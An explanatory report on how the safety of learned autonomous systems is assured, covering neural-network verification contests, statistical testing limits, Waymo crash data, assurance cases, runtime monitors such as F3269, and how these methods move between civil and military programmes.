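Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part, on 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven teams and 24 main sets, with 3,373 problems in all. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of those problems (94 percent) by finding either a proof or a counterexample.

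ACAS Xu has become easy to verify. Three tools settled all 186 of its problems, and one of them, PyRAT, took about two seconds on each of the first 28. Some of the gain comes from graphics processors, but the leading tools also use a better method. They calculate a range certain to contain each unit's value, and split the problem only if the resulting range for the output is too wide to settle the question. In the shuttle's network, h₁ is at least 4 and h₂ at least 0 at every distance up to six metres. The braking is therefore at least 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which proves the property without splitting.

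The results on other networks show that size alone doesn't determine difficulty.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled by the winning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 36, all by counterexample |

Another tool, ACT, settled all 200 of the transformer problems, so the choice of method can matter a lot. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign readers.

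The property usually proved for image networks is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label when each pixel of a given picture changes by no more than a small amount. In one of the harder sets, the permitted change was 1/255 of the brightness range, a single step on the usual scale. Such a proof covers only one picture and its near-copies, and nobody can define a region that contains every picture of a wheelchair. Proofs are therefore much more useful for networks that take a few physical quantities as input, such as ACAS Xu, than for networks that recognise people or vehicles.

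A proof can also be wrong because the program that produced it has errors. The competition organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which still finished fourth, and one from the winner. Rounding is another problem, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the real network rounds numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

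Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If a leading verifier can be built that way, a manufacturer of cars or armed drones probably no longer needs a specialist research group to get one. The same mathematics applies to both products. Ladner and colleagues thank the US Air Force among their funders.

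### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis extends a proof from one output to the motion that follows. The tool begins with a set of possible starting states, then calculates a set containing every command the network could give and another containing every state the machine could reach before the next command. It repeats these steps for the whole period. If none of the sets includes a forbidden state, the machine is safe for that period, provided the equations describe it correctly. To avoid leaving anything out, the tool makes each set slightly too large, and the excess can build up. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition with four tools and 12 control problems. One tool, CORA, took 33 seconds to prove that a simulated quadrotor would settle at its target height within five seconds. On a spacecraft-docking problem, its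 sets grew so fast that it could give no answer, although ordinary simulations looked stable. Training can make a controller easier to verify. CORA needed 412 seconds for a robot controller with standard training, but about two seconds for one trained on whole sets of states.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Where proof isn't possible, engineers test, and they have to decide how much a run of successes shows. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, testers usually look for the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance:

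(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 47,000 trials in total. For an expensive missile fired 30 times without a failure, the limit is still about 1 in 10.

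The true failure rate may be far below this limit. The limit also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Strictly, then, a developer who retrains the software has to start counting again, unless there is some other reason to think the new version is at least as safe. Moving to a new city also breaks the assumption, as does an enemy who deliberately changes the conditions.

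### The 275 million miles

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the rate for human drivers in the United States at the time as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it was at least as safe, a self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

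No developer had driven close to the required distance. GlobalSpec quotes Susan Paddock, one of the researchers, as saying that the highest total at the time was about 1.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would have shown only that the cars were less than about 210 times as deadly as human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

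Developers could wait for other kinds of evidence or put the cars on the road and learn from use. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that cars released early might improve sooner and so save more lives overall, but a crash by an immature car could turn the public against the whole industry.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has since learned a great deal from use. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly the distance in the RAND estimate, which concerns miles without a death, but Waymo's main results are about injuries. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

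Injury rates are more useful than death rates for this purpose because injuries are more common. The table gives Waymo's crash rates up to March 2026, when it had driven 220.6 million miles. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate below the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 0.8 million |
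| An airbag goes off | 0.30 | 1.68 | 1.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 13 million |

Waymo's cars have had crashes in all of these categories, so the company compares its crash rates with a benchmark. The benchmark predicts about 50 serious-injury crashes over this distance, and Waymo's cars had about three.

Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73 percent, rather than 82. Waymo makes no such correction to the serious-injury benchmark.

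Waymo's results apply to a limited range of conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped beforehand. Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways, and the cities in the comparison get no significant snow. Waymo is now preparing to operate in Denver, where snow is significant. Miles driven in Phoenix are useful evidence about Denver only to the extent that the cars and the driving are similar.

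These miles also came too late to justify the first driverless trips. Waymo calls its crash data retrospective and uses separate methods to judge whether its software is ready for the road. One of its earlier studies compared the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a model driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. This is a stricter standard than the average human driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

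### Simulating the rare cases

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so engineers use scenario simulation to concentrate on dangerous moments. They describe a situation, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked ambulance, and run the driving software through thousands of versions with different speeds, distances and lighting. They can also search automatically for versions that make the software fail. The US military has funded some stress testing of this kind for robots.

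Suppose a person steps out in front of the hospital shuttle once in 1,000 trips. If the shuttle avoids a collision in all 30,000 simulated cases, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 failure in 10,000 step-outs. Multiplying the two rates gives an upper bound of one collision of this kind in 10 million trips. Showing the same on the real campus would take about 30 million trips without such a collision.

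But the simulator may be wrong, in which case all 30,000 results are wrong in the same way, and more runs would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong answer. For example, suppose the simulated brakes slow the shuttle at 8 metres per second squared, but the real ones manage only 4 on a wet road. Ignoring any delay, the simulated shuttle stops from 20 km/h in 1.9 metres and the real one in 3.9. The real shuttle would therefore hit a person who stepped out three metres ahead, even though the simulated one would stop in time.

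Other errors are harder to find. Simulated camera images may lack the glare and dirt of real ones, and simulated pedestrians do only what their programmers thought of. The estimate of how often people step out may also be wrong, and any error in it directly affects the final figure.

Engineers can look for these errors by repeating some of the simulated scenarios on a test track. Suppose they stage 60 scenarios with dummies, and the real shuttle behaves as predicted every time. By the 3/n rule, the simulator could still be misleading in up to 5 percent of scenarios, which is 500 times the failure rate they want to rule out. Closing that gap by statistics alone would take about 30,000 track tests, and the engineers would then have little need for the simulation. In practice they rely on physical knowledge, such as measurements of the brakes in different weather, to argue that the simulator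 is accurate where it matters. A very low failure rate from simulation therefore always depends partly on engineering judgement.

### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case sets out such judgements so that others can challenge them. UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires the developer of a driverless vehicle to write one. The developer must address a list of subjects, including sensors, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, and have the case independently assessed. The standard sets no pass mark or required number of miles.

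AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, focuses on the learned component. In its six stages, developers define what the component does within the larger system, derive its safety requirements, justify the data, train the model, verify it, and check it again once it is part of the machine. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument that the component is safe. For the shuttle's camera network, a requirement might be to report a person ten metres away. The developers would then have to show that their pictures include enough people using wheelchairs or crutches, and enough rainy days.

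A small part of the shuttle's assurance case might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the argument | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | In daylight, without snow and at up to 20 km/h, the shuttle hits fewer than 1 in 5,000 people who step out ten metres ahead. | The four sub-claims below |
| Sub-claim 1 | The camera network misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these people. | A test on 30,000 pictures, with no misses |
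| Sub-claim 2 | Whenever the camera network reports a person within ten metres, the braking network commands at least 4 m/s². | A proof from a verifier |
| Sub-claim 3 | If the command is weaker than that, a monitor applies the brakes itself. | Conventional verification of the monitor's code |
| Sub-claim 4 | The brakes then stop the shuttle within seven metres, and they fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 stops. | Track tests on wet and dry roads, and the manufacturer's failure records |

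The case is weaker than it looks because the 30,000 pictures came from only 300 films, each showing a person crossing the road. The testers took 100 frames from each film. Frames from the same film are nearly identical, so a network that finds the person in one will probably find them in the next. The test therefore contains only about 300 independent trials, and the upper limit it puts on the miss rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

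Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. It defeats the main claim even though the other three sub-claims are true, because the braking network and the monitor respond only to people the camera network has reported.

The developers could film 30,000 separate crossings, accept a much weaker claim, or add a laser scanner that detects people independently of the camera. If each sensor misses at most 1 person in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person at most once in 10,000. But heavy rain may blind both at once, so a reviewer could question whether their misses are unrelated.

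An assurance case helps only if its writers look for such doubts. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people responsible had treated the case largely as paperwork. They had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had missed serious dangers.

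An independent assessor is one protection against this. UL 4600 also calls for developers to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the vehicle is in service. The shuttle's operator could compare the camera's reports with the laser scanner's after every trip. If the camera missed 20 people in the first 1,000 crossings, the operator would know that even the weaker limit of 1 in 100 was wrong, possibly before the shuttle had hit anyone.

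## How did these methods get from civil programmes to weapons programmes, and back?

Automatic ground-collision avoidance grew out of work on automated attack. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* dates the start of the research to the mid-1980s and includes the Automated Maneuvering Attack System in its timeline. Engineers flew this system on the AFTI/F-16, a fighter modified to test new technology. The system steered the aircraft through low-level attacks, so the pilot needed protection against hitting the ground while the computer was flying.

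### From fighters to a civil standard

By the 1990s, protecting pilots in ordinary flying had become a goal in its own right. The US Air Force was losing four or five aircraft a year to crashes into terrain, and the Swedish air force's rate was about twice as high, according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a page on an F-16 enthusiasts' site. Sweden joined the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin in testing an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on the F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA later completed 103 more test flights, and in 2010 the laboratory handed the work to three fighter programmes, as Air Force Magazine reported. The F-22 office chose a different system, but the F-16 received Auto GCAS in 2014, and the F-35 received it in 2019, about five years earlier than planned.

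NASA then took the technology into civil aviation. Between 2012 and 2017, a team led by Mark Skoog restructured the software so engineers could adapt it to any type of aircraft. A fighter can avoid almost any hill by pulling up hard, but a light aircraft may not climb fast enough to clear a ridge. NASA therefore gave the new version a choice of turns as well as climbs, and much more detailed terrain maps. The team also began working with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator.

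From 2015, the team added monitors that kept the drone inside a geofence and found it somewhere to land in an emergency. The monitors' commands can conflict, so the engineers built a central function, which they called the Moral Compass, to choose between them. It gives control to the task with the most serious consequences, under rules that put human safety above property and property above the mission. For example, if a survey drone is nearing the edge of its permitted area when a crewed aircraft approaches from the other side, the drone should avoid the aircraft, even if it has to cross the boundary. The whole design is called the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). In some circumstances it may let the drone be destroyed to protect a crewed aircraft, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*.

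According to Hook and Skoog, the FAA responded, "you have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy". ASTM formed a working group to turn the idea into a standard and published F3269 in October 2017.

That account comes from two of the people who did the work, and the standard also draws on other earlier work. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the drafting of the second edition and traces the idea through the Simplex papers of 1998 and 2001 and two studies for AFRL, from 2013 and 2015. Several people involved worked in both civil and military aviation. The drafters thanked staff from the FAA, GE Aviation and AFRL, including Kerianne Hobbs, first author of *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Stephen Cook, who had chaired the working group for the first edition, was by then at Northrop Grumman, which makes military aircraft.

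The draft second edition included Auto GCAS, a fighter jet system, as an example in an appendix, so civil designers who read the standard could learn the method from a military aircraft. Other examples were civil, including an autopilot for light aircraft that keeps learning in flight, with the human pilot as a second backup, and a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area.

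The Pentagon was also involved in the supposedly civil stage. NASA worked with the FAA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense on its Resilient Autonomy project, which developed EVAA further. The project was meant to inform the FAA's certification rules and to prepare for uncrewed aircraft that fly without a radio link to an operator. The defence contractor MTSI worked on it with NASA from 2018, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *A42 Lit Review* (2021). NASA began testing the improved ground-collision system on a Lancair light aircraft in 2019. NASA expects the Air Force to install this version on future F-16s, which would return the software to the aircraft it came from.

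### A boundary monitor for a missile

NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, where Skoog's team worked, has also helped to test a safety monitor for missiles. If a missile heads towards people outside the range during a test, a person on the ground traditionally has to send a radio command to destroy it, which becomes difficult when the missile flies beyond the line of sight. An autonomous flight termination system does this job on board by comparing the missile's GPS position with boundaries that engineers load before launch.

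In September 2025 a US Navy team put such a system on a crewed NASA aircraft, which flew across virtual boundaries to imitate a missile going off course. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) reports that the system issued the termination command after each boundary crossing and when the testers simulated a loss of GPS. The system also switched itself off, as intended, after the aircraft crossed a predefined gate. The test cost less than half as much as similar tests using the usual methods.

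The system uses safety software from the US Space Force, and space rockets already carry such systems. NASA contributed an aircraft, test staff and experience with immature technology. Agte and colleagues wanted to give missile programme managers enough confidence to adopt the system, and after the flight they were still looking for a programme to take it. The monitor would be part of a real weapon, but its purpose is to protect people around a test range.

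### Shield AI brings the standard back

Skoog has also been involved in Shield AI's use of F3269. In autumn 2024 the company began Resilient Shield, an internal research project, with his new firm, Level 5 Autonomy Labs. The project's monitor follows the multi-monitor approach that Skoog had developed at NASA. The only detailed account comes from Shield AI itself, in Logan's article of December 2025.

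The last test he describes took place that November on a Bearhawk 5, a small propeller aircraft. The team combined ground-collision avoidance with a "well clear" function, which keeps a suitable distance from other aircraft. They tried four kinds of encounter: overtaking, meeting head on, crossing at a shallow angle and climbing into another aircraft's path. They also placed the aircraft between traffic on its right and terrain, and it avoided both with a climbing left turn. This was a useful test of the combined design because separate monitors might have turned the aircraft away from one danger and into the other.

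The encounters relied on ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft report their positions. Civil traffic usually transmits it, but an enemy fighter would not. Shield AI planned next to handle aircraft that don't broadcast their positions, and then to connect its monitor to the collision-avoidance equipment that airliners carry. It also intended to include the monitor in its Hivemind development kit by mid-2026.

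It is unclear whether the company met that date. Neither its announcement of a combat-drone contract in June 2026 nor its July agreement with Honeywell mentions the monitor. Under the Honeywell agreement, Shield AI will supply its kit and consider Honeywell's safety-critical equipment for its own drones (Hasson, 2026, *Honeywell Aerospace, Shield AI collaborate to advance development of autonomous aircraft*). The deal takes military software towards airliners, and it could therefore also bring civil avionics into military aircraft.

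In October, Shield AI said its software had helped Honeywell achieve autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54 (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). That would be a ninefold reduction in development time, but certification and military approval come later, and the figure doesn't show that a safety monitor shortened either.

### The combat aircraft that use Hivemind

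Hivemind has been adopted much more widely than its monitor. The US Navy has flown Hivemind on the BQM-177A, a jet-powered target drone that stands in for other aircraft in tests. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, said that after a 16-month project the drone had flown a mission autonomously beyond its remote operator's sight. NAVAIR plans more development and fleet exercises.

Hivemind is also on the Air Force's new combat drones. It flew several of them in formation on 26 October 2026, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the drones practised tactics against enemy aircraft too far away to see.

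Shield AI's position in this programme is less settled than its publicity suggests. In June, Shield AI (2026) announced a "production contract" for the drones' autonomy software. On the same day, Mehta and Marrow (2026) reported in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* that Shield AI, Anduril and Collins Aerospace were still competing to supply it. Both accounts can be true if the contract pays for work during the competition, but Shield AI did not mention its rivals in the announcement.

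The Air Force buys the autonomy software separately from the aircraft, using a common set of interfaces called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. It can then replace the software without redesigning the airframe. F3269 similarly lets a developer update the complex function while the trusted parts stay the same, but this similarity doesn't show that the architecture requires a runtime monitor.

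Reliable Robotics is a clearer example of a civil link. The company is seeking FAA certification for a system to automate aircraft, and it also advises on the Air Force architecture. Its chief executive, Robert Rose, told Defense and Munitions that the certification work was "the reason we have a seat at the table". He hopes to give military aircraft the same level of assurance as civilian ones.

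Hivemind is also going into a much cheaper weapon. According to Shield AI (2026), the Pentagon chose it in May 2026 for LUCAS, a drone that flies into its target and explodes. LUCAS costs about $35,000 and copies the Iranian Shahed 136 (Breaking Defense, 2026). US forces had used LUCAS in combat on 28 February, before the Hivemind selection, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program*. Shield AI planned a demonstration in autumn 2026 in which one operator would direct a swarm.

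The company says it has experience with such weapons. In TWZ's *U.S. Military’s LUCAS Kamikaze Drone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, its co-founder Brandon Tseng traced the LUCAS work partly to attack drones in Ukraine. According to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, its president, Ryan Tseng, claimed that munitions assisted by Hivemind hit their targets at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts. If he is right, Hivemind is already used on weapons. But a hit rate measures effectiveness, so it doesn't show whether these munitions carry the monitor from Resilient Shield.

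### Assured Autonomy: a monitor that anyone can download

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to find ways to trust machines that contain learned software. One of its teams worked at Collins Aerospace, which makes civil and military avionics. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how the team used the first edition of F3269 as the pattern for a monitor on a taxiing aircraft. A Pentagon programme was therefore using a civil standard within three years of its publication, and the standard had itself drawn heavily on Pentagon research.

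In the demonstration, a neural network looked at camera images and estimated how far the aircraft was from the centre of the taxiway or runway. A controller used the estimate to steer. The team didn't try to prove that the network was right. They made separate estimates by older methods and used them to decide whether the aircraft was likely to leave the pavement:

- The preferred monitor calculated the aircraft's position from GPS.
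- If GPS was missing or less accurate, a conventional vision program looked for the painted line.
- If neither was available, an inertial system worked out the position from measurements of acceleration.
- A further monitor checked whether the network's input resembled its training data. It helped the system decide when it could return to normal after an intervention.

A selector chose the position estimate with the highest confidence, and another component then commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft may never have to halt and block the runway.

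The team trained some networks badly to see whether the monitor would catch their errors. One network, trained only on morning images, had to steer at four in the afternoon, when the light was different, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Another, trained on afternoon images, had to steer at noon, and the monitor again slowed or stopped the aircraft. These examples show the monitor working, but they don't give a failure rate.

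Cofer also questions the whole approach by asking whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. On a taxiway they can, because the safe area is a painted strip and stopping is usually safe. The programme's later problems included some in which the aircraft cannot stop, such as avoiding other aircraft and deciding whether to abandon a landing.

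Collins made the project's code, papers and videos public. Boeing supplied the test problem, and the team exported its assurance argument to a NASA tool. A civil drone maker or a missile manufacturer could use the published material without telling anyone. Collins is now one of the three competitors for the combat-drone software, but there is no public evidence that its drone software contains the taxiing monitor or anything derived from it. The documented link is that Collins employed both teams, so a transfer of know-how is plausible but unproven.

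### ACE and the AI-flown X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, or ACE, was openly about combat. It began in 2019 and used dogfighting to study how far pilots could trust an AI. In August 2020 DARPA held a contest in simulation. Heron Systems, a small company, won it, and its program then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. The program often fired at its opponent head on, a manoeuvre that training rules forbid because the aircraft may collide. The next stage of ACE used a real aircraft, so a collision could hurt people.

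That aircraft was the X-62A, an F-16 with computers that let it imitate other aircraft. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024 and said the teams had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

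Those changes would be very hard to make under an ordinary approval process, which might require engineers to verify every new version. The X-62A allowed them because its safety didn't depend mainly on the AI. The aircraft's own systems could disconnect the experimental software if it exceeded set limits, and so could the safety pilots on board. The AI also had to follow the training rules for human pilots, including those on distance from the other aircraft. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, which is encouraging, but 21 flights are far too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if none had failed, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in seven flights.

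DARPA released much less from ACE than Collins did from Assured Autonomy. The agency released a video, some flight statistics and general descriptions of the safety arrangements, but not the software that flew the dogfights or the name of the winner.

Shield AI bought Heron in 2021, and its software was among the programs that flew the X-62A. Shield AI therefore had direct experience of ACE when it supplied Hivemind for the YFQ-44A. The Air Force has also been converting ordinary F-16s into test aircraft for autonomy, partly to prepare for its combat drones. ACE and the drones probably share code, since companies rarely discard software that has worked, but the public record doesn't show which parts were reused or whether the X-62A's safety limits were passed on with them.

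### Stress tests from a Pentagon project to driverless cars

Carnegie Mellon University developed ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures) with funding from the Pentagon's office for test resources. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison et al., 2018) explains the method. A robot's software consists of many programs that send one another messages, such as a speed or a list of obstacles. ASTAA intercepts or imitates these messages and inserts values the software may handle badly. It then checks whether the software crashes, freezes or breaks a safety rule, and helps engineers find the smallest change that caused the failure.

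A simple fault shows why this works. Suppose the hospital shuttle has a rule that cuts any commanded speed above 20 km/h to 20. A faulty sensor program divides zero by zero, and the computer stores the result as a special value meaning "not a number". The test for whether this value is greater than 20 comes out false, so the rule lets it through to the motor, which may respond unpredictably. Engineers who test the rule with speeds of 10, 20 and 30 would not find the problem.

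Over five years, the researchers tested 17 robots, autonomy systems and software libraries from industry and universities. They found hundreds of bugs and analysed more than 150 of them. Many were mundane, such as mishandled numbers, missing data in messages and lists that exceeded the expected length. The results don't show what share of all faults ASTAA can find, and it can't check whether a robot that handles every message correctly has made a sensible decision. But crashes caused by bad numbers make both delivery robots and armed robots unsafe.

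Two of the researchers, Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, founded Edge Case Research, which sold stress testing and safety advice to developers of self-driving vehicles. Koopman also led the drafting of UL 4600, the standard for driverless-vehicle safety cases. Here, the researchers and their method moved from military-funded work to civilian products. The method was older than ASTAA. In the 1990s, Koopman had used awkward inputs to test operating systems in Ballista, a project DARPA helped to fund.

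### Applied Intuition, from cars to defence

Applied Intuition comes closest to the usual picture of civilian technology entering the military. Qasar Younis and Peter Ludwig founded it in 2017 to sell simulation tools to companies developing self-driving cars. Customers also use the tools to compare each new version of their software with the last. In 2022 the US Army and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, hired the company to provide similar tools for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, a planned uncrewed ground vehicle.

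Engineers can easily reuse much of a driving simulator for military vehicles, which also have wheels or tracks, cameras, and obstacles to avoid. But they have to add rough ground, jammed radio links and people trying to deceive the vehicle.

In 2025 the company, which began with cars, announced the purchase of EpiSci, a defence software firm whose AI had also flown the X-62A. The deal brought in people and code from DARPA's dogfighting programme. The company now offers software to control military vehicles as well as tools to test them. No public evidence connects its simulation results to the approval of a particular autonomous weapon.

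### A loop with mixed funding

The table grades each link by the strongest kind of transfer that the evidence supports.

| Link | Strongest evidence | Furthest documented point |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 collision avoidance to NASA's civil version | Shared code, heavily reworked | Flight tests on light aircraft and small drones |
| NASA and Air Force research to F3269 | People and ideas | A published civil standard |
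| F3269 to Shield AI | Standard and people | Tests on light and remote-control aircraft |
| NASA test work to the Navy's missile monitor | People and a test aircraft | Flight on a crewed aircraft |
| F3269 to Assured Autonomy | Standard | Taxiing demonstration and public code |
| Assured Autonomy to combat drones | Shared employer only | No documented use |
| ACE to combat drones | People, and probably code | Flights on the YFQ-44A |
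| ASTAA to self-driving firms | People and ideas | Commercial testing |
| Applied Intuition's car tools to defence | Shared tools | Army vehicle development |

"Civilian to military" describes Applied Intuition's first move into defence and Reliable Robotics' advisory work reasonably well, but it doesn't fit ASTAA and describes only half of the monitors' path. Collision avoidance passed from the Air Force to NASA, then into a civil standard, and then to a company that builds combat autonomy. Civil and military public funding supported much of that work, so it makes little sense to call the method itself civil or military. The path is better described as a loop, although the product changed on each pass. The F-16 system protected a pilot, NASA's version warned a pilot or protected people near a drone, and Shield AI's version is meant to protect an aircraft with no pilot.

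The use of these methods in autonomous weapons has not been publicly documented. Auto GCAS is in service on armed aircraft, but those aircraft have human pilots. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that both of the Air Force's new combat drones have fired missiles in tests and are on order for production. Nobody has publicly shown that either drone carries a monitor built to F3269, or that such a monitor helped either win approval. The Air Force is keeping most of the drones' capabilities secret, so a monitor may be on board without outsiders knowing. Shield AI has less reason for silence, since it advertises both its flights and its safety work, but it has not yet announced a combat drone flight that used that safety work.

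## Which parts of a civilian safety case fail in a weapon?

Much of the hospital shuttle's assurance case would hold if an army bought the shuttle to carry supplies around a base. The proof about the braking network would still be valid, and the brakes would stop the vehicle in the same distance. But if the army mounted a gun on the shuttle and sent it to the front, engineers would have to rebuild the argument, because a civilian case relies on assumptions that don't hold in war.

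| Assumption | Hospital shuttle | Armed vehicle or drone |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can describe the operating conditions in advance. | Weather and traffic vary, but nobody rearranges the campus to confuse the shuttle. | The enemy hides, sets out decoys and jams signals. |
| Failures are roughly independent. | A dirty camera on one shuttle doesn't affect the others. | One trick can fool every copy of the software on the same day. |
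| A safe fallback exists. | The shuttle stops and waits for help. | Stopping may expose troops or lose the weapon. |
| Harm is always a failure. | Every injury counts against the shuttle. | The weapon's purpose is to cause harm, and only some of that harm is a failure. |

### Conditions that an enemy can change

An army can write an operational design domain for a weapon, such as open country in daylight, but it can't stop the enemy from changing what the weapon's sensors pick up there. Camouflage is a cheap way to do so. Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured its effect in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026). They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged, and scored it out of 100 for naming the right type and drawing an accurate box around the vehicle.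 The detector scored 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on pictures of vehicles under branches, nets and other covers.

Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still plainly visible in the pictures. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The test included the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, tanks that opposing armies use in Ukraine, so mistaking one for the other could lead to an attack on friendly troops.

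The researchers then used a general-purpose image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the detector's score to 69.9 without making it worse on uncamouflaged vehicles. A version tuned for multi-spectral camouflage, which hides vehicles from other sensors as well as cameras, did better on that type but scored 64.9 overall. An enemy could therefore look for the disguise that the developers had prepared for least.

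Performance can also vary widely within one war. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a general image model, without extra military training, on 289 pictures of vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It classified 81 percent correctly in one video, 88 percent in another and 45 percent in the third. The researchers link the differences to video quality. Engineers need to learn which conditions cause such errors, but the researchers' tool for grouping errors isn't yet reliable enough to identify those conditions without human help.

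A detector's good score on civilian images is weak evidence that it will work on military ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff from the arms makers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 80 new videos from military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify their type. The best scored 29.3 out of 100, and on a stricter measure none reached 10 for small objects seen from the air. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised the leading model's score on aerial views from 18.7 to 25.8, but lowered its score on ground-level views from 29.7 to 21.9.

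These scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. Some detectors lost marks for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter in practice. The models were also fairly small, suited to real-time use, and larger ones generally did better. Even so, the group concluded that developers need to train on military images.

### Failures that happen together

Heavy rain may happen to blind the shuttle's camera and laser scanner together, but an enemy would look for something that defeats both, such as thick smoke. Jamming can similarly cut off a drone's GPS and radio link together. Suppose each fails in one flight hour in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, the drone loses both at once in about one hour in a million. A jammer that blocks both signals causes this double loss in every drone in the area whenever the enemy switches it on.

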